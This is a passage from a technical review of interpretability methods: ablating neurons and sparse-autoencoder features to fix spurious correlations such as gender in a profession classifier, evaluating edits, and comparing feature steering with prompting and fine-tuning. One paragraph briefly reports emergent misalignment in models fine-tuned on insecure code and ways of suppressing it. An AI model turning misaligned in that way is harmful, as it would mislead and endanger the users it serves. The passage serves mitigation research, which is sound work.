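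Looking for the neurons responsible, Sandoval then used Monitor's code to pick eight that were more active in the chat format than in a format that worked. Steering them towards their values in the working format never corrected the answer. This is poor evidence against Transluce's result, because eight neurons are far fewer than 500 and the selection method excludes any neuron that is equally active in both formats. It would miss one that responds to 9.11 as a verse in either format, even if the error depended on it.

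Replacing the output of the attention heads in layer 10, the parts of the model that carry information between tokens, did correct the answer. Sandoval recorded the heads' output in the working format and inserted it into the failing one. The same swap in layer 9 or 11 failed, and the reverse swap in layer 10 produced the error. Sandoval also reports that any eight of the layer's sixteen even-numbered heads were enough, that seven were too few, and that odd-numbered heads never worked. A head's number is only a label, so this pattern would be very surprising and needs an independent replication.

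Other details in Sandoval also call for caution. The main text lists the "Q:" and "A:" layout as a format that fails, but an appendix lists it as the format that always works. Sandoval counts 1,000 trials for the main results, but the model was set to choose the most probable token every time, so repeating a prompt adds almost no evidence. A comparison with other models reports error rates such as 95% and 5% from ten runs each, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

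The repair is also narrow. In the question-and-answer format, the model got only two of five pairs of decimals wrong, and the swap corrected 9.8 and 9.11 but not 10.9 and 10.11. The model answered correctly for 8.7 and 8.12, which is a problem for every explanation so far. The Bible explanation predicts a mistake because verse 8:12 comes after 8:7, and the whole-number explanation predicts one because 12 is greater than 7.

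Both repairs could still act on the same process. For example, the heads in layer 10 might pass on information that activates the Bible-verse neurons in later layers. One could check this by making Sandoval's swap and measuring those neurons' activations. If the activations fell as the answer changed, that would connect the two results. If the activations stayed the same, the model would have reached the right answer with those neurons still active.

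Transluce has since developed a better way to look for the neurons responsible. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compute attributions on a simplified copy of the model, in which they hold the non-linear part of each operation at its value for the current input. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the integrated gradients they used as a baseline. To test a set of neurons C, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and calculate

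faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model favours one answer over another, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means the chosen neurons reproduce the model's full preference. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons scored close to 1 on a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs.

The same method could test the Bible explanation without choosing neurons by their descriptions. Researchers could rank neurons by their attribution to wrong answers on one set of decimals, ablate the top 200 on a different set, and only then read the descriptions. If Bible-verse neurons contribute to the error, they should be much more common among those 200 than in the model as a whole. Arora and colleagues also prefer to set ablated neurons to their average values rather than to zero, because zeros can put a model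 into a state it never reaches in normal use. Trying both on the 500 Bible-verse neurons would show whether the 21-point gain depends on that choice.

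## Removing components described as irrelevant to the task

Transluce ablated Llama's Bible-verse neurons because the Bible has nothing to do with comparing decimals. The same reasoning can be used generally to repair classifiers that rely on spurious correlations. A person ablates the components whose descriptions name something irrelevant to the task. If this makes the classifier less accurate, the person retrains its final stage with those components still ablated.

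Removing these components is most useful when the training data can't reveal the fault. Suppose every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that relies on gender and one that relies on profession would both get every training example right, so developers can't tell from training accuracy which one they have built. But someone who reads that a component responds to female names knows that the component shouldn't affect the answer.

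### Neurons that read printed names

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes an experiment that planted a fault in a network by printing the correct class name in the corner of half the training pictures. The trained network classified 69.9% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 58.8% when each picture had a random class name printed on it.

Hernandez and colleagues separately ablated each of the 300 neurons described as responding to text and measured how far accuracy fell on a validation set (pictures held back from training). They then removed the neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose ablation had reduced accuracy least. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points (a net gain of 49 correct answers on a test set of 1,000), which recovered 44% of the accuracy lost because of the text.

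The number 13 came from watching accuracy on the misleading pictures, which a developer unaware of the fault wouldn't have. Hernandez and colleagues also tried a rule based only on the validation set, stopping at the last point before accuracy on it fell for good. With this rule, they removed eight neurons and recovered 3.1 points, or 28% of the loss.

The order of removal may have limited both gains. The validation pictures resembled the training pictures, so half of them had the correct name printed on them. A neuron that is good at reading names raises accuracy on those pictures and would therefore be among the last removed, although it probably does the most harm when the name is wrong. Measuring the damage from removing each neuron only on validation pictures without printed names would avoid this problem.

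Most of the gain depended on the descriptions. When Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the neurons by the same measure and removed them regardless of their descriptions, accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by less than one point. The ranking also contributed, by selecting 13 of the 300 neurons whose descriptions matched.

The researchers also used descriptions to study which neurons an ordinary ImageNet classifier needs. Removing neurons described with many adjectives or prepositions hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. Removing neurons whose descriptions combined very different things hurt it less, and such neurons can also cause mistakes. For example, one neuron's description mentioned both animals and vehicles, and when the researchers pasted a military vehicle onto an unrelated picture, the classifier labelled the picture "amphibian". A search for irrelevant concepts might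 miss a neuron like this, because the classifier has to recognise both animals and vehicles.

### Image neurons chosen by a score or an agent

Descriptions are unnecessary if researchers already know which feature is irrelevant and can measure it. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) scores each neuron by how much it responds to a picture's background instead of the object. The paper then trains a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, on only the neurons that respond least to the background. It measures worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of pictures where the classifier does worst. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, keeping the best 50 neurons raised worst-group accuracy significantly, and keeping as many as 260 still helped.

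On DINOv2, a newer image model, the same selection made the results worse. Its neurons had more similar scores, probably because most of them mix background with object. A person choosing which neurons to remove from their descriptions would have the same difficulty, since removing any of them would also remove something useful.

Human labels for one model can also be used to correct another. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a method called SpuFix, which starts from directions in a ResNet-50 that people have labelled as valid or spurious for a class. SpuFix then looks for directions in a second classifier that are active on the same pictures as the spurious ones, and removes them, so the labelling only has to be done once. However, it can't find spurious correlations that only the second classifier has.

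MAIA, the agent that tests its own hypotheses about vision neurons, can select the neurons itself. Its developers gave it a dog-breed classifier trained on pictures that paired each breed with a particular kind of background, and asked it to find neurons that respond to one breed whatever the background. MAIA can test this by generating pictures of the same breed in different places and measuring the activation. The developers then retrained the final layer on only the neurons MAIA had picked, and the classifier did better on pictures with new pairings of breed and background. MAIA's experiments check each description before the edit, a step that the keyword search for text neurons lacked.

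### Professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the repair to a language model. They used a collection of real biographies labelled with profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They call the method SHIFT, and it has five steps:

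1. They ran each training biography through Pythia-70M, averaged the activations at the second-to-last layer over all the tokens, and trained a linear classifier on these averages to tell professors from nurses.
2. They used attribution to estimate how much ablating each SAE feature would change the classifier's answers on the training biographies, and kept the 67 features with the largest estimated effects.
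3. They read each feature's exemplars from general web text, along with the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated the feature. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
4. They ablated those 55 features whenever the classifier ran.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still ablated. They left Pythia's own weights alone.

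One of the removed features was active on words related to women in biographies of women, and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another feature, active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), was kept.

They compared SHIFT with several alternatives, including concept bottleneck probing. That method represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. The table gives percentage accuracies on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so 50% means that its answers weren't correlated with gender.

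| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data (upper bound) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

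The first two columns also reveal where the accuracy changed. Let t be the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and u the accuracy on everyone else. Since the groups are equal in size,

profession = (t + u) / 2

gender = (t + 100 − u) / 2

and therefore

t = profession + gender − 50

u = profession − gender + 50

The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the people who fit the pattern and 24.5% of the others. Ablation lowered the first figure by about 7 points, to 92.5%, and raised the second by 60 points, to 84.5%. Retraining brought them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

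The gender figure fell from 54.0% to 52.0% after retraining on biased data. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in those biographies, so the classifier would have relied on gender again if it could still detect it. The result suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

### What the readers contributed

The ranking reduced roughly half a million features across 16 SAEs to 67, which was few enough for people to check. But it could not have separated gender from profession, because both predicted the label perfectly in the training data.

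The readers judged features well compared with a method that used gender labels. For that comparison, Marks and colleagues ablated the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, a selection that requires information a developer with only the biased data wouldn't have. Ablating the features the readers chose gave the same accuracy on profession and higher accuracy on the worst group (76.0% against 62.9%).

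It is less clear how much the result depended on judging each feature correctly. The readers rejected 82% of the features they saw, so a careless reader who rejected nearly everything would still have agreed with them on most features. One could test this by ablating all 67 features, or a random 55 of them, and then retraining the classifier.

Marks and colleagues planned to repeat the procedure with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether that had more to do with gender or profession. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential components for this task, giving features an average of 81.5 out of 100 and neurons 36.0. Ablating 55 neurons chosen using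 the gender labels didn't solve the problem either, leaving accuracy on the worst group at 41.5%.

The experiment tested people who read exemplars and output tokens directly, without machine-written descriptions. If they had relied on such descriptions, some errors would have mattered more than others. If a feature that responds to women's names had been described as "nursing", the fault would have stayed in place, but confusing two kinds of female name would have done no harm. The task only requires deciding whether a feature is relevant, which is easier to get right than describing exactly what activates it.

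### A cheaper ranking and larger models

SHIFT's ranking requires gradients from the whole model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace them with a method called CircuitLasso. It takes the SAE features at one layer, averages each over the biography, and fits a linear classifier by minimising

prediction loss + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... )

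where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights on the features. The second term makes large weights costly, so most end up close to zero. Yin and colleagues then rank the features by the size of their weights, pick out the ones related to gender by hand, and set them to zero.

Guo and colleagues found that rankings based only on observed activations can be poor predictors of what an ablation will do. CircuitLasso largely avoids this problem because its classifier takes the feature values directly as input. Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the classifier's score, so zeroing the feature removes exactly that amount. But the method repairs a new classifier built on SAE features, so a developer whose existing classifier uses the model's ordinary activations would have to replace it.

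On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso reached 90.5% accuracy on profession and 75.8% on the worst group. With retraining, it reached 94.2% and 88.7%. These results are close to SHIFT's. Yin and colleagues also tested two larger models. Each cell in the next table lists accuracy on profession, then accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
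| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| Linear probing on SAE features | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

Ablation alone worked much less well on these models than on Pythia. It reduced gender accuracy from almost 80% to between 50% and 53%, but raised profession accuracy by only 3 to 11 points. The old classifier had relied heavily on gender, and it predicted profession poorly from the remaining information. Retraining was therefore essential, and after it both methods performed about as well as the classifier trained on balanced data.

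Concept bottleneck probing did nearly as well without anyone having to read features. On Gemma-2-9B, its worst-group accuracy of 91.5% tied with the best feature-based method. It also relies on human judgement, since someone has to list relevant keywords. That is easy when the task is telling professors from nurses, but would be much harder when judging whether an answer is helpful. Reading features might have a bigger advantage on such tasks, though these experiments don't test that.

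CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. It took 36.5 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT, and 107.4 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908.4. These times exclude the manual reading, which probably takes far longer. The best annotator in Choi and colleagues' study took 3.6 minutes to describe each component. At that rate, reading the 59 features that CircuitLasso selected on Gemma-2-9B would take about three and a half hours. Judging relevance may be quicker than writing a description, but the 13 minutes saved on ranking would still be a small part of the total.

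The comparison on Pythia is also inconsistent. Yin and colleagues list 49 selected features for SHIFT, but the accuracies they report for it are identical to those Marks and colleagues got by ablating 55 of 67 features. The running times and accuracies may therefore come from different runs.

### Scoring the repair without a reader

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing SAEs. The score is

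S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias. For the human-judged experiment on Pythia, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

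In one version of the test, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaces the human reader. It sees five exemplars of a feature and the five tokens the feature most promotes, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept. Karvonen and colleagues checked these ratings against 60 they had made by hand. Agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to rate related features as unrelated. The researchers had already used disagreements to adjust the prompt, so agreement on new features could be lower.

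The other version has no reader at all. The researchers train a probe to predict gender, then rank each feature by

attribution = (d · p) × (a₁ − a₀)

Here d is the feature's direction, p is the probe's, and a₁ and a₀ are the feature's average activations on text with and without the concept. A feature ranks high if it pushes the probe towards its answer and is much more active on one gender than the other. The test then ablates the top features, regardless of their descriptions.

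Across SAEs, scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81. The version without a reader is therefore a reasonable way to compare SAEs, and it takes only seconds. But training the probe requires gender labels, so somebody must already suspect that gender is a problem. The original method was useful for debugging because a human reader could notice an irrelevant signal that nobody had thought of, such as a feature for the layout of a particular website.

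If no one reads the features, the test also doesn't measure whether they make sense to people. Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE, with random weights, did relatively well on a related test that didn't use a language model as a judge. That test ablates the features for one class and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. They attribute the result to the untrained SAE having about 9,000 features active at once, in a layer with only 2,304 dimensions. Anyone reading the features would have noticed the problem, since random directions are unlikely to have a coherent meaning.

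A high score doesn't always mean that the ablation removed a bias. On Pythia-70M, the classifier relied more on gender, and ablating gender features raised profession accuracy from 72% to as much as 91%. On Gemma-2-2B, the classifier relied mostly on profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ablated the profession features to get a change large enough to compare SAEs, which raised gender accuracy to 83% and cut profession accuracy to 65%. This shows that the SAE separates the two concepts, but it also made the classifier more biased towards gender.

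The score also depends heavily on the SAE and on how many features the test ablates. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated 20 features chosen by a gender probe in Pythia-70M. For professors and nurses, a single large SAE scored 0.047. A set of eight SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones had failed to reproduce, scored 0.066. If the bias lowered the classifier's accuracy by 31 points, as in the original experiment, a score of 0.066 would mean recovering only about two of those points.

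Eight independently trained SAEs scored only 0.021. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that these contained more than 20 similar gender features, so ablating 20 left others in place. Without that limit, a person searching all the descriptions for gender might have found the rest.

### When the SAE lacks the right features

Careful reading can't help if the SAE has no feature for the irrelevant concept. SAEs trained on general text tend to miss rare concepts, so Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, train them further on text from the area of interest. For the biographies task, they gave a search system five biographies and had it retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text. They trained the SAEs on this text and then used them in SHIFT:

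| SAEs used in SHIFT | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General, retrained classifier | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised, retrained classifier | 93.4 | 51.9 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to an eighth of the features | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| General, cut to an eighth, retrained classifier | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
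| Specialised, cut to an eighth, retrained classifier | 93.2 | 52.1 | 88.5 |

The main result is a gain of 12.5 points in worst-group accuracy, from 76.0% to 88.5%. But Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels to choose the features, and used accuracy on a separate set of biographies to decide how many to ablate. Their figures for the general SAEs are the same as those Marks and colleagues reported for features chosen by human readers, so the comparison may mix two ways of choosing features. After retraining, the difference shrinks to half a point.

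The smaller SAEs give a cleaner comparison. With only an eighth of the general features, ablation left the gender figure at 68.2%, and retraining the classifier didn't lower it. The classifier evidently kept using gender information that was outside the features the researchers could ablate. Specialised training brought the figure down to about 52% with the same number of features. None of this depended on descriptions, but it bears on when to trust them. If the gender figure is still high after someone has removed every feature described as gendered, the SAE may be at fault rather than the person reading the descriptions.

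### Ablating during fine-tuning

SHIFT retrains only a small classifier on top of a model whose weights stay fixed. Casademunt and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuning the model itself in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They used exemplars to interpret directions in the model's activations and identified those that represented unwanted concepts. They then removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn to fit the training examples without them. The fine-tuned model runs with nothing ablated, whereas a classifier repaired with SHIFT needs features ablated every time it runs.

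One test of ablating unwanted directions during fine-tuning targeted the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code. Ablation made misaligned answers much rarer, with no change to the training data. OpenAI's researchers had reduced the same problem by steering a model away from its "toxic persona" feature after it had become misaligned. Ablation during fine-tuning is meant to stop the model from learning the behaviour at all. This relies more on interpretation, because the person choosing the directions has to recognise an unwanted concept before there is a finished model whose failures could confirm the choice.

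## Testing what an edit changed and whether another fix does better

The repairs to the professor classifier were easy to judge because the researchers had a balanced test set, in which gender no longer predicted profession. Someone who edits a deployed model has to build a similar test set. Suppose a medical model recommends antibiotics too readily to patients who have a cough and have just taken a long flight, and a developer ablates 20 SAE features described as "air travel". The model now recommends rest to the patient whose case prompted the edit. The edit may have worked, or it may have made the model less likely to recommend antibiotics to anyone, including people with pneumonia.

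### Four tests of an edit

The developer should begin with fresh cases, meaning ones that played no part in choosing the features. A convenient measure comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, who studied edits that change a single fact in a language model. If p is the probability of the wanted answer before the edit and p* is its probability afterwards,

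rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

This score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, so raising the probability of "rest" from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. A high score on the original cases but a low one on fresh cases suggests that the developer picked features specific to the original cases, or that the failure has several causes and the edit addressed only one.

Next, the developer ablates 20 other features as a control. These should be about as active on the test cases as the chosen features. Monitor's randomly selected neurons probably didn't meet this condition. One control set is not enough, because even with 19, a chosen set that was no better than the rest would come first one time in 20 by chance. If ablating the controls repairs the failure just as well, the edit may be worth keeping, but its success isn't evidence that air travel had anything to do with the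 failure.

The third test looks for damage, starting with cases that resemble the failure but where the answer should stay the same. For these, Hase and colleagues use

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p* − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The denominator is the largest change possible, so a score of 1 means the edit changed nothing. If the model used to recommend antibiotics for a pneumonia patient with probability 0.9 and now does so with probability 0.45, the score is 0.5. The developer also needs to test ordinary medical questions and some on which air travel matters, since a long flight raises the risk of a blood clot. If the model gets worse only on the travel questions, that suggests the features were useful. Worse answers to unrelated questions suggest that some of the features are polysemantic, or that the edit pushed the model's activations outside their normal range.

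Finally, the repair has to hold when the wording changes. A patient might write "I landed from Tokyo this morning" and never mention a flight. The paraphrases that Hase and colleagues used also begin with unrelated text, which shouldn't affect the answer. If the failure comes back, the ablated features probably responded to particular words, and other features represent the same idea in other phrasings. The developer should then look for those other features, because ablating the original ones more aggressively won't help.

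### What a feature responds to and what it makes the model write

An edit can fail these tests even if the description behind it was accurate. Most descriptions cover what activates a component, but an edit's effect depends on what the component does to the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature whose activating examples are about bidding and competition, but which promotes the word "war" and its equivalents in other languages. This suggests that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who steered with this feature to get more text about auctions would get text about warfare instead.

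To measure how often descriptions miss a feature's effect on a model's output, researchers steered a model with the described feature while it continued openings such as "I think that", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model read the description and all three sets of texts, and picked the set that seemed to match. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. A separate input test checked whether sentences written to fit the description activated the feature more than neutral sentences did.

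Two other methods base descriptions on a feature's effects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights to find the words the feature promotes or suppresses most. The other amplifies the feature on 32 short texts and records which words' scores change most. An explainer then turns either list into a description. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test.

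| Evidence behind the description | Gemma-2-2B features: input | Gemma-2-2B features: output | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons: input | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Exemplars, best of many attempts (Transluce) | – | – | **89.8** | 39.0 |
| Output weights | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | **45.8** |
| Changes after amplifying | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
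| All three kinds of description joined | **57.7** | **66.9** | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Transluce's neuron descriptions, which Monitor uses, were the best guide to what activates a neuron, but they were only slightly better than chance at predicting what the neuron makes the model write. Output-based descriptions predicted this better, though their score of 45.8% is still poor. A single neuron may affect the text too little for any description to match it reliably.

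Output-based descriptions did not always do better than exemplar descriptions. For SAE features in the Llama-3.1-8B base model, exemplar descriptions passed 71.8% of output tests, compared with 64.2% for descriptions based on output weights and 72.0% for those based on amplifying the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a list of words can't easily express some features, such as one that tracks position in the text.

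The output-based methods take little compute, since the first needs only one matrix multiplication per feature. They can also help with features that never activate on the text collection and so have no exemplars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts built from output-based descriptions and word lists to activate 62% of such features in one group of Gemma SAEs, but only 9% in another.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure a feature's effect directly. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and look at the words its direction promotes. For whichever of these words the model now ranks highest, they compute

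P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the amount by which amplifying the feature raises P. One Gemma feature that responds to the word "primary" has an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it did nothing until the model broke down and wrote "school school school", as if continuing the word "primary". Amplifying a hair feature with an output score of 0.81 produced "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. As in Liu and Deng's study of Llama, features in early layers mostly track the input, and those in late layers mostly affect the output.

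A low output score doesn't rule a feature out as the cause of a failure. An early feature that detects flights could pass that information to later layers, which then favour antibiotics, without making the model write about aeroplanes. Ablating the feature on the failing cases would reveal this effect. The score is more useful for finding features that can add a subject to the text than for choosing which features to remove.

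### Polysemantic components and outdated suspects

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical component that encodes both sports and geography. If a developer ablated it to stop a model from bringing up football when it shouldn't, testing only on football questions would not reveal the damage to geography. If a broader test does reveal the damage, the developer can look for an SAE feature that represents only football, or apply the ablation only when the prompt is about football.

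Their experiments address a different problem: the important components can change. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and repeatedly identified which weight matrices mattered for a task. The set changed considerably during training, even on a task where the model was already more than 85% accurate. It changed more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers, which contain the neurons and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. A weight matrix is far larger than a neuron, so the result may not carry over exactly. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model after identifying suspect components should search again before editing.

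### Later layers that compensate

Ablating a component that contributed to a failure can also have less effect than expected, because later parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

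*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same effect for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several models. It occurs in many later layers but is imperfect, noisy and much stronger for some heads than for others. It happens partly because some MLP neurons erase what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a wrong answer's score and these neurons then subtract 0.8. Ablating the head removes the 2.0, but the neurons then have nothing left to erase, so the score falls by only 1.2.

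A developer who sees only a small improvement after ablating a component might therefore overlook that it caused much of the failure. To check, the developer can record the activations of later components before and after the ablation. If some change in a way that makes the wrong answer more likely, the developer can repeat the ablation while holding those activations at their original values. If the failure then shrinks much further, compensation was hiding part of the first component's effect. Both studies measured compensation on ordinary predictions, so it is still unknown how much it interferes with repairing a particular fault.

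### Where a fact is and where editing works

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to edit a behaviour is the place responsible for it, using facts in GPT-J, a model from 2021. To find where the model processed a fact, they used causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", added noise to the subject until the model could no longer answer "Seattle", and then put back the original activations in a few adjacent layers. The more this restored the answer, the more information about the fact those layers carried.

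They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one layer, to make the model give a false answer. Across 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%, so knowing where the model carried a particular fact barely helped in choosing which layer to edit.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, which is closer to ablating a component. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

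In later work, location matters more if it is precise enough. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers. On a set of false facts, its method changed the intended fact more successfully than other methods that locate a fact before editing it. It also left unrelated facts alone more often, though the edited model's text was somewhat less fluent. The older methods often changed facts that were similar to the target but unrelated to it, so precise location may matter most for the third test.

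A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited location was the right one. Wang and Veitch (2025) found this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, where they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. They picked the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads worked far better than doing the same to random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this result would be enough to show that the 16 heads were the right location.

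They then replaced the simple direction with an edit trained to favour true answers. Applying the trained edit to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but applying one to 16 random heads often worked as well too. They also picked 24 heads at random and edited them one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had looked important beforehand.

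The control components have to get the same treatment as the chosen ones. This is simple for plain ablation, since setting activations to zero involves no training. For a method that tries several kinds of edit and keeps the best, as Barez proposes, the developer has to run the whole search on the controls too. Otherwise the chosen components may do better only because the developer put more effort into editing them.

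### Prompts, fine-tuning and labelled examples

Passing all four tests shows that an edit works, but adding a sentence to the prompt might work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such options. It takes 500 feature descriptions from Neuronpedia for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and tests whether each method can make the model include the described concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. It uses ten instructions per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five for the final test.

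A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any rating is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge beautifully but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

Several of the alternatives learn from 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which contain the concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, and steers with the result. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training only a small addition to its weights. For prompting, another model wrote an instruction to include the concept. The table also includes results from Arad and colleagues,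 who reran the SAE test on Gemma-2-9B and then dropped features with an output score below 0.1.

| Method | Average of four layers | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | **0.894** | **1.075** | **1.072** |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature matching the description | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
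| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE feature, rerun by Arad and colleagues | – | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, rerun with high output scores only | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples did not improve steering, as one would expect if the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that produce it. For every method that steers activations, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to Neuronpedia's descriptions, because those descriptions often name particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

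### Replies to AxBench

Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times from selecting features by output score. Some of that improvement came from rerunning the test, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for about three-quarters of the gain over the original figure. At layer 20, most of the gain came from the filter, but the score did not rise steadily with the cut-off. It fell from 0.373 to 0.338 when the cut-off was raised from 0.001 to 0.01, then rose to 0.546 at 0.1.

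The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose features pass the filter, while LoRA and prompting were tested on all of them. A developer who needs to steer one particular concept may find that its feature fails the filter. The output score is still useful in that case, because the developer can rule out the feature with a single run of the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They took posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and labelled a feature with a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and inactive in others. Steering Gemma-2-9B with the best-matching features roughly equalled AxBench's LoRA result on several forums but remained below prompting. Scores for prompting also rose, so part of the gain probably came from the simpler labels. The same approach didn't steer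 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well.

The two replies explain the failure differently. Arad and colleagues attribute it to features with no effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same output score as one of their filters, and removing that filter made only a modest difference. Their features also steered better than random ones when both sets had their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so better labels can't be the whole explanation either. Matching features to tags may have favoured common, well-defined topics that are easy to steer.

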